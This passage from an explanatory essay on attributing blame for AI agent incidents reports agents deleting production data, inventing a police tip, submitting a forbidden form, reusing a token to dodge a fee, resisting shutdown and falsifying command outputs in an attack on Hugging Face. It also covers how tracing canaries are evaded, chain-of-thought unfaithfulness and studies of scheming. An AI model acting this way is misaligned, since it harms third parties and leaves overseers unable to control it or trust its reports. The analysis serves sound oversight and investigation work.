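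If the operator told the truth, he gave the agent a standing role as an independent contributor, and the agent decided for itself which projects to approach and how to respond to a rejection. The wording of such a role can matter as much as a direct order. An operator who tells an agent to be stubborn and outspoken, rather than courteous, has asked for something like this post, even if he didn't have Shambaugh in mind.

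The operator's admission that he let an agent loose on strangers with little supervision is probably true, because it reflects badly on him. His denial that he commissioned the post is less trustworthy, because he would be expected to deny it either way and his anonymity makes him difficult to question. The agent also stayed online after Shambaugh had complained in public, so for a time the operator either wasn't watching it or was content to let it continue. His disclosure established that a person was running the agent but left open who decided on the attack. The AI Incident Database, which holds a copy of Shambaugh's post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), still says in its incident title that the agent "allegedly" published the attack.

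### What "user error" meant at Amazon

When Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a production environment and caused a 13-hour outage, the company called it "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Huang, like Medsker and Virmani, objects to that explanation. The engineers had authorised a tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to decide that deleting the environment was the right fix.

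On that account, the human set only the goal. The agent's command worked because its permissions were broad, but that doesn't explain why the agent sent it. Permissions are generally weak evidence of what someone was told to do, because people routinely have access to far more than anyone wants them to use, as a cleaner with keys to every office has access to the desks.

Amazon still has a case, because a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, and narrowing those permissions is an easy and reliable remedy. "User error" would also be a fair description if the engineer had seen a proposal to delete and recreate the environment and approved it. To settle the dispute, one would need the engineer's original request, any confirmation the tool asked for and the engineer's answer, since the permissions alone don't establish what the engineer approved.

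The word "user" is also misleading, because the user was an Amazon engineer. Amazon had also built and run the agent, so calling the engineer a user shifted the blame from the company's product to its employee. Huang reports that Amazon had told its engineers a few weeks earlier to use the tool for at least 80 per cent of their weekly work. An employer that presses people to rely on a tool is partly responsible for how they use it, even if one of them set the permissions badly.

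### A false tip and a forbidden form

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories, one of which is "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". This category seems to include at least two very different acts.

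The better-documented one happened on 18 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody investigated it.

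Anthropic told the model not to make purchases, log in, create accounts, give personal data or send anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Banning logins and purchases without mentioning forms suggests that forms were allowed, although false evidence in a murder case could count as destructive. A model told to perform tasks on random pages will sooner or later fill in whatever form it finds. The submission is therefore more attributable to Anthropic, which was both operator and developer. Inventing a witness is more attributable to the model, because nobody had asked for one and the model could have closed the page.

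Anthropic believes Claude was apparently only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, the tip was not deception, which requires such an aim. The police mainly disputed how much this matters. They objected that an AI system had presented an invented account as coming from someone who knew about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". They also called it unacceptable that Anthropic had taken more than two months to find and report the tip.

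Both sides agree on what the model submitted and when. The account of the model's aim depends on Anthropic's reading of its own records, and Anthropic says its view may change. In September it revised its explanation of the break-ins it had disclosed in July, adding "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of those break-ins, with access to staff and transcripts. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that the October disclosure showed the need for the same kind of outside verification.

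Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that in the other act an agent submitted a federal government form after being explicitly told not to. Cross gives neither the wording of the ban nor the agent's reasons, so the agent may have lost or misread the instruction. If it had the instruction and understood it, this submission belongs to the fourth degree and is more informative about the model than the murder tip, although the tip received most of the attention.

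Third parties, rather than the operator or user, set some of the restrictions in Anthropic's disclosure. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the agency's fee. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The researcher set the goal, but a user who doesn't mention a third party's fee hasn't given permission to evade it, so the choice of means was the agent's.

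### Who gains from the wrong label

An operator who ordered something harmful can claim that the agent went rogue. The claim is believable because agents do such things, and the victim has no logs to disprove it. The operator of MJ Rathbun may well have been honest, but someone who had dictated every word of the post could have made the same statement. Some people also pass off their own work as an agent's to attract attention, as on Moltbook.

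Vendors have the opposite incentive. A model fault may affect every customer, while a fault in one engineer's permissions affects one customer and requires no change to the product. That gives a company like Amazon reason to favour "user error" even when the explanation is incomplete. Vendors can also gain from making an agent look independent, since independence is part of what they sell. In its espionage report, Anthropic both blamed the attackers for manipulating Claude, which its evidence supports well, and described a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", which is harder to reconcile with the approvals it describes elsewhere.

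When one company is both developer and operator, it can choose which of its own roles to blame. Anthropic's admission that its instructions did not rule out forms counts against Anthropic as an operator and in favour of Claude as a product. The admission seems accurate, but it also leaves Anthropic with the easier fix, which is to rewrite an instruction rather than retrain a model.

### Why victims often cannot find the operator

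None of this can begin until somebody knows whose agent it was. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* why that is difficult. The victim sees messages, account names and network traffic, none of which identifies the company that hosts the model or the customer who is using it. The vendor's logs link every call to its model with an account, but the vendor doesn't see what the agent does in the outside world, so it can't tell which of its many simultaneous sessions caused the incident.

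Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026. It detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic showed that the agents were OpenAI's, and no one could make the connection until the two companies' investigations converged. The Philadelphia police learned where their tip had come from only because Anthropic told them. Investigators can often trace an operator through platform records, payments and court orders, but only one case at a time. Watermarks in a model's output can show at best which model wrote a text, not whose account it came from.

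### Tracing an agent with planted text

Chocron and colleagues propose to plant something distinctive where the agent will read it and then look for it in the vendors' logs. They call the planted content a canary. The procedure has four steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority puts a canary into something the agent is about to read, and notes the time at which the agent reads it.
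3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches its own logs for that window and produces a ranked list of matching sessions. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result to the authority.

The simplest canary is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference code in a message to customer support. In tests where the operator did not try to evade detection, a search found every code the researchers had planted in a conversation. Codes on web pages were sometimes lost when other software summarised the page before the agent read it.

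A malicious operator can have another program rewrite all incoming text, which destroys such codes. For these cases, the authority plants properties that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood, habits of speech or choice of topic. Each property is common, so the authority relies on a secret combination. It draws a set K of k properties from a list of n. If F is the set of properties that the vendor's classifier detects in a session, the session matches when

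|F ∩ K| ≥ m

A match requires at least m of the planted properties to appear. The list for conversations has 30 properties, so there are 142,506 ways to choose five. An operator who knows the list but not the choice would have to suppress 28 of the 30 to be sure of avoiding a match at m = 3. Many of those properties carry information that the agent needs for its task.

The next table gives the results with five planted properties. "Reworded" means that the operator's program paraphrased everything. "Targeted" means that the program had the list of properties and rewrote each one it found.

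| Setting | Needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found, reworded | Found, targeted | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most to anyone who might be accused under the scheme. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the time window, a rate of 1.5 per cent would produce about 150 false matches. With nine planted properties and six needed for a match, the number would fall to about 20, but the vendor would then find only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. A match on properties therefore gives an investigator a lead, but it is far from proof and is much weaker evidence than a match on a unique code.

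Targeted rewriting defeated the scheme in most conversations, though it had drawbacks for the operator. In a separate test with nine planted properties, the vendor still found 84.7 per cent of the conversations after rewriting, which removed 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers in the messages. An operator could also discard every conversation that contained enough of the listed properties to be suspicious, but in the tests this meant discarding 84 per cent of ordinary conversations, which would ruin most scams.

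The scheme may work less well in practice than in these tests. A small language model generated the conversations, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise. The scheme also needs vendors to cooperate, and it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

The canary method also requires an agent that somebody can still reach, or at least a record of what the agent read. MJ Rathbun answered comments on GitHub, so an unusual code in a reply would probably have reached its model. The authority would have had to ask several vendors, because the agent used several. The Philadelphia agent submitted one form and moved on, so nobody could send it a code afterward. But Chocron and colleagues also allow any long passage to serve as a canary if only one session read it in the time window.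 The police had the text of the murder page and the time of the tip, 11:27 p.m., which might have been enough if anybody had suspected an AI system.

A successful trace leads to an account, whose holder may have ordered the act, forbidden it or been unaware of it. The vendor's log can also help establish which, because it contains the instructions the model received and the text it wrote in reply. In the matplotlib case, a logged order to attack Shambaugh would have contradicted the operator's version of events. If the blog post was not in the logged outputs of any model the agent used, a person probably wrote it.

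## What evidence can show about an agent's reasons

People can disagree about why an agent acted even when the vendor's log contains everything the agent read and wrote during the incident. They may disagree about cause (what would have prevented the harm), knowledge (what the agent's information showed when it acted) or intent (which outcome it was trying to bring about). Evidence that settles one of these often has little bearing on the others. PocketOS's log could prove that the agent sent the deletion command without showing whether it knew the volume held live data.

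### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors, which include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to one use: how somebody worded the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent then did, and are the causes closest to the harm. "Cognitive" here refers to faults that an observer can see in the agent's output and does not imply a human-like mind.

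A cognitive error can occur at any of four steps. Suppose the garden machinery firm's agent deletes the live customer table. The agent made an observation error if it overlooked a tool output that named the live database. It made an understanding error if it took "the old customer list" to mean every customer. It made a decision-making error if it restated the ban on deletions and emptied the table anyway, and an execution error if it chose the right table but typed the wrong name.

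Because the framework is meant for finding fixes, its categories don't always separate cases that differ in intent. Decision-making errors include both forgetting a goal and putting a user's request above the system prompt, so an agent that lost track of a rule could be grouped with one that overrode it.

Public information often isn't even enough to establish which step failed. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant disclose private data. Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories show that the scaffolding did not filter the email out, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of changes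 to Microsoft's defences.

They recommend that developers and operators keep the following for investigators:

- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with timestamps and identifiers
- the exact version of the model and system, settings such as the random seed, and a log of changes to the training and scaffolding
- for each tool, what the agent tried to do with it, what came back, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before and after

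A public incident report could contain a redacted version of the log. After a severe incident, investigators might also need to run the same model in the same environment. Privacy concerns and storage costs limit how long companies keep this material. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a breach of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt out of storage. If a victim complains after two months, the log may no longer exist.

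The table is a rough guide to how much each kind of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | Cause | Knowledge | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Strong on the order of events | Shows what text reached the model | Suggestive if the agent kept trying for one thing |
| Prompts and permissions | Show what made the act possible | Show which limits the agent received | Weak |
| Chain of thought | Weak by itself | Strong if the agent stated the fact, weak if it didn't | Suggestive |
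| Later explanation | Weak | Weak | Weak, but offers a claim to test |
| Training records | Can explain a general tendency | Little | Little about a single run |
| Re-runs | Strong | Strong if the investigator varies the agent's information | The best available |

### Logs, prompts and permissions

An action log establishes the order of events, which an investigator needs to determine what would have prevented the harm. At PocketOS, the agent found the token before it sent the deletion command, so a token without deletion rights would have prevented the deletion. But a log may omit events outside the agent's view. For example, a browser agent leaves a series of snapshots, which may not show whether the agent or its user accepted a website's terms in an earlier session.

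A log is limited evidence of what an agent knew, because it shows only that text reached the model. A warning on line 900 of an error message may have had no effect on what the agent did next, even though it was part of the input. Investigators have to infer intent from a pattern of actions. If an agent tries a fourth route to a file after three refusals, it is probably trying to get the file, though the log won't show why.

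Prompts show which limits applied if the investigator has the exact text the model received, not just what somebody wrote. The OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta researcher's emails had lost her instruction to wait, so her original message would have been misleading evidence of the instructions it was working from. The wording of a prompt also affects how easily an investigator can tell whether the agent disobeyed. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for a "concise" summary with a request for a three-sentence summary, and only the second sets a clear standard.

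### How far to trust a chain of thought

A chain of thought looks like a direct record of an agent's reasons, and researchers have spent several years testing whether it is one. They distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. Faithfulness is how accurately the text describes the computation that produced the model's answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures it by having a second model read the first model's answer and reasoning on one question, then predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. The more the reasoning improves the prediction, the more faithful it counts as. Monitorability is whether a reader could detect a particular influence on the answer. To measure it, researchers add something that changes the model's answer and check whether a monitor can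 detect the influence from the reasoning alone.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls for evidence of both faithfulness and monitorability because good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other. For an agent, the links between the reasoning and the action, and between the action and whoever is monitoring it, can also fail.

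Many of the tests plant a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one in which researchers reordered the answer options to favour one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option, and their reasoning never mentioned the order. Later models that reason before answering do better, but a 2025 experiment cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that they still acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

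The text can also diverge from the computation when there is no hint. One model wrongly calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had invented reasoning to support an answer it had already been given. The invention was visible in the internal record but not in the text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases where the reasoning contains nothing false but omits an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model did.

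Most of these examples are questions that a model can answer without writing much down. Research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. When it doesn't, the text can be "performative" and continue long after the model has reached its answer. An agent that plans a break-in over many hours probably needs its written reasoning, so its chain of thought should be better evidence than the hint experiments suggest. Deciding to send a single deletion command may not require any written reasoning.

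Investigators also have to read an agent's reasoning alongside its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents, including ones they were inclined to disagree with. In 65 per cent of one set of cases, a Claude model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and departed from the source without comment. The two models' outputs were similarly unfaithful. Claude's reasoning alone would have looked like responsible caution, and a reader would have needed the original instruction to notice that the model had replaced its task with another.

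These findings suggest treating admissions and silences differently. When one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, that was good evidence that it had this information. Had it not mentioned scope, that would have been poor evidence of ignorance. The admissions in this case are also more credible than most, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The researchers suspect this is because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought.

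Training can remove this advantage. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI researchers in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than that of a previous-generation model. It also discusses the possibility that models will deliberately reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it.

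### Explanations after the event

A model's explanation of what it did is weaker evidence than its chain of thought, because the model writes the explanation after the act and in reply to a question. The question is often an accusation, which makes a confession a natural reply. Anthropic also found with Mythos 5 that the answer can depend on who the model expects to read it.

Still, an investigator may be able to check part of an agent's explanation. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and its log would show whether it had. Testing a claim about reasons, however, requires an experiment. *Would this change your answer?* tests explanations by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. In one of its examples, a model said it chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* because the show was popular. If that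 were the reason, the model should be just as likely to choose an equally popular show.

An investigator could test the PocketOS agent's main excuse in the same way. The agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. The investigator could rerun it from just before the delete command, adding a notice that the live system used the same volume. If the agent still sent the command, the mistaken guess would not explain much.

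### Training records

Training records can show where a tendency came from. An investigator who knows that human raters scored a model's answers, for example, can check the scores for bias. A log of changes lets investigators compare a model before and after an update. Even complete records may not be enough. OpenAI had all of its own records when GPT-4o began to flatter users, but could offer only a tentative explanation.

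These records are of little use for working out an agent's aim in a single run. A reward for finishing tasks might explain why a model often breaks rules, but the garden firm's agent could have been trained that way and still deleted the table by mistake. Outsiders also rarely see the records. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and data. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked developers for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not yet described how to do one.

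### Re-running the agent under changed conditions

Investigators can put Ward and colleagues' test for intent into practice by re-running an incident with one thing changed and counting how often the agent repeats the act. Anthropic did this when it replayed its models' break-ins. The UK AI Security Institute ran a large study of this type, partly in response to Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms of research on scheming.

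In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 artificial workplaces in which a model could do something its users would not want. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert about AI. They varied 12 features of each workplace independently, with a few exceptions, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The newest were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which their makers have since replaced.

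Six of the features were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system that misbehaves because misbehaving serves its goals:

- whether the system prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the misbehaviour would work
- whether its reasoning is private

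The other six should matter less to such a system. They were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the reasoning section.

The analysis estimates how much each feature shifts the probability, P, that the model misbehaves:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

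Here b is a starting level for a given model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature's current setting. Adding to a c multiplies the odds of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs, the odds are 1 to 9. A feature that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger relative change than one from 50 to 54.

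To compare the two groups, they measured how far each improved the model's fit to the data. Let A be the improvement from the strategic features alone, B the improvement from the others alone, and C the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

(A − B + C) / 2C

Suppose A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100. The strategic features alone achieve 60 per cent of the full improvement, and they add 50 per cent of it when the other features are already present. The formula gives the average of the two, 55 per cent.

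The actual share was slightly over half, and for most of the 17 models with usable data it was between 30 and 70 per cent. It did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with the humans' goals, telling the model not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. In 92 per cent of the cases where goals and conflicts had a marked effect, they increased misbehaviour.

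Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference to the models' behaviour. This was one of the smaller effects, but it bears most directly on intent, because an agent that suppresses a message to change a decision has no reason to do so if the decision can't change. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were responding more to the drama of the situation than to the consequences of their actions. But the models may have missed the clues about consequences, which were subtler than the clues about conflict. The clues about conflict often filled several paragraphs.

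In the study, more capable models were more sensitive to conflicting goals. Much of the effect in recent Claude models came from a workplace scenario where a user asked the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. The study counted not sending it as misbehaviour, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which may have been sensible.

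Models seldom misbehave, which is a difficulty for all such experiments. The first versions of these workplaces typically produced no cases of misbehaviour, so the researchers had to adjust them. Suppose someone keeps rewriting a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Almost any change might have had that effect, because the rewriting had selected a version whose exact combination of details happened to produce misbehaviour. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. The workplaces remained contrived, and the Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in a test. The results are therefore better evidence about which circumstances influence models than about how often agents misbehave at work.

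### Why some models resisted being shut down

A dispute from 2025 shows how much re-running a test can settle in a single case. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown so that it could finish, sometimes even when Palisade had told it beforehand to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign of a survival drive.

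Researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the warning | 7% |
| Advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that allowing shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
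| Original wording, but shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure, 93 per cent for Gemini, counts anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so it is not the rate at which Gemini sabotaged the shutdown. The researchers also tested o3 and o4-mini with the clarified instructions, with and without the threat of replacement, and neither model resisted in 500 runs.

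The last row of the table is the most useful for judging intent. The model stopped resisting once it had nothing left to finish, so it had probably been resisting in order to finish. The fourth row counts against a strong survival drive, because such a drive should have appeared there. The researchers concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous about which order took priority. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival that clear instructions could override.

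Palisade replied that it had never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and agreed that they were largely trying to complete their task. But it had tried similar clarifications and found that they did not eliminate resistance in every model. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. Palisade also argued that, with enough searching, one can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour and another that produces it. A result therefore means more if it took little searching, and Palisade said it had seen the resistance on about its second attempt.

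Calling the original instructions "ambiguous" goes slightly beyond what the experiment can support. A model might not understand that a shutdown order comes first, or it might understand the order but give it less weight than the task. Clearer and more forceful wording would help in both cases. The new instructions also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped responding in the belief that the order required this. The model's reasoning provides some evidence of confusion. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance notice, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

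Other critics did not find the explanation very reassuring. Theorists have long expected AI systems to resist shutdown because being shut down would prevent them from reaching some other goal, so a model that resists to finish its maths is doing what they predicted. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a goal supplied by the prompt is much safer than one a model has in every context, because a developer can attach limits to it and tell the model that the limits come first. That depends on the developer thinking of the right limits. An instruction about shutdown may not stop an agent from bypassing a different safeguard that the instruction doesn't mention.

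### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had most of these kinds of evidence but could not re-run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore had to infer the agents' reasons from what the agents had done and written.

Wijk and colleagues spent two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days on site. On the first visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that they had slightly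 over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

Some of the records were unreliable. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained command outputs that agents had faked, and the automated search for fakes missed others, including one by the agent that founded the message board. By 19 July agents could also alter the message board, and OpenAI did not copy it until the following day. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed much there.

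The transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 worth of free computing credit and produced well over a thousand pages of reports. They missed a large part of the data for one early graph and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one described an attacker's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Some of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

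OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, explains in a summary of the report that these questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier message boards or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest.

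Critics called the team too small and the questions too narrow. Some refused to call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI decided what the investigators saw and published and could decline to invite them next time. One critic said that American transport accident investigators have better access. Another thought the team should have withdrawn when it couldn't study how the agents had first learned to cooperate. Several objected to using a model to investigate its possible accomplices, because this would fail badly if the models really were conspiring.

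The investigators concede much of this. They write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. But they stand by their findings. They took no payment, spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. They argue that they could not have studied so much material in the time without AI help.

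The critics are right that the inquiry cannot explain where the behaviour came from or how OpenAI handled it. Its findings about the agents' reasons vary in strength, partly because the analysts are known to be biased towards charitable interpretations. Charitable analysts would tend to overlook evidence that agents knew they were out of bounds, so the many explicit admissions are fairly convincing, particularly as the report quotes several. The claim that no agent considered the attack part of its task is weaker because that search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The search for attempts to deceive humans covered all the transcripts, but charitable analysts would tend to conclude too easily that such attempts were rare.

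A re-run would test the agents' motives more directly. OpenAI could restore the model, restart copies of it from the point where the agents joined the attack, and truthfully tell some of the copies that no scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. The copies would need the message board as it stood then, because many of the agents had joined after reading what the others were doing.

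## Who answers for the act when the machine has no legal mind

Even if a re-run showed why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it would not settle who has to pay for the damage. Most claims for compensation depend on what people and companies did, and a court can decide them without finding out what the software's goal was. Criminal law is harder to apply because many serious offences, including hacking, require that a person meant to do the act or knew what they were doing, and an AI agent is not a person in law.

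### Liability without a guilty machine

Suppose the garden machinery firm's agent empties the customer table, and a customer who loses money as a result sues the firm. In a negligence claim, the customer must prove that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable firm would have been, and that this caused the loss. The broad credential and any missing backup are the main evidence. The agent's aim matters only as far as it affects what the firm should have expected.

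Product liability targets the maker. In most American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so the customer might point to a model that asks for confirmation before deleting anything. American courts long treated software as information or a service, which kept it largely outside these rules. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes a shift. In a case against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot, the judge let the family's design claims proceed. That was an early ruling about a consumer chatbot, and courts may treat a coding tool sold to businesses differently. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product, but it covers lost data only if nobody used the data professionally, which rules out the firm's customer list.

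Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. Forbidding the conduct doesn't necessarily protect the employer. In an 1862 English case, a London omnibus company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One disobeyed and caused a crash, and the company was liable because he had been doing his job, though in a forbidden way. The garden firm's agent, which broke a rule to finish its assigned import, is in a similar position to the driver.

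Agency law covers acts that one party, the agent, does on behalf of another, the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal's instructions allow. It has apparent authority if the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. If a firm tells its purchasing agent to "restock for spring" and the agent orders 400 mowers, the firm may have to pay for all of them, even if it wanted only 40. American statutes already allow "electronic agents" to make contracts that no human has reviewed.

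*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024, shows that a court may need to know little about a machine to decide who answers for it. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the website contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$812 because Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It did not have to decide why the chatbot had given the wrong answer.

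Vicarious liability is harder to apply to machines than these examples suggest, because it normally requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong. Cullen O'Keefe, who argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, points out that the law imposes duties on persons. An AI agent is not at present a legal person, so it has no legal duties to breach. A court that wants to treat the agent as an employee therefore has to decide what standard to judge its conduct by.

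### Ayres and Balkin on risky agents

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a standard of liability that doesn't depend on intention. They worry that if liability requires intention and AI programs have none, a company could gain immunity by using a program. They hold that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

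Ayres and Balkin borrow two techniques that courts already use on people. Courts sometimes ascribe an intention, as when they treat someone who acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain as having intended it. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts also sometimes ignore intention and compare conduct with an external standard, such as reasonable care. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use the program. Where the human standard is already stricter, as it is for a financial adviser with fiduciary duties, the program would have to meet it too.

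Liability always falls on people or companies. They may be liable for what a program does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for hosting one that foreseeably harms its users or others.

Ayres and Balkin apply this to a language model that invents a list of crimes when asked what a certain person has done. If the victim is a public figure, American law requires "actual malice", meaning that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They argue that it makes no sense to look for malice in the model, or to compare it with a careless journalist, since it does not research a story as a journalist does. They compare it with a badly designed product, whose designers would be liable for carelessness in choosing the training material, testing the model or filtering its output. Ordinary defamation law applies to a user who publishes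 the list, because the user is a human with intentions. A user who wrote the prompt to obtain defamatory material, true or not, would have acted with actual malice.

Ayres and Balkin would drop the mental element because, they argue, it exists largely to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had understood their effect, because people unsure what counts as a threat might otherwise censor themselves. Fear of liability can't silence a program, but it might lead the developer to make the model refuse to discuss politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse malicious defamation merely because listeners might want to hear it. This is only a partial answer, because the developer in their example has shown no malice.

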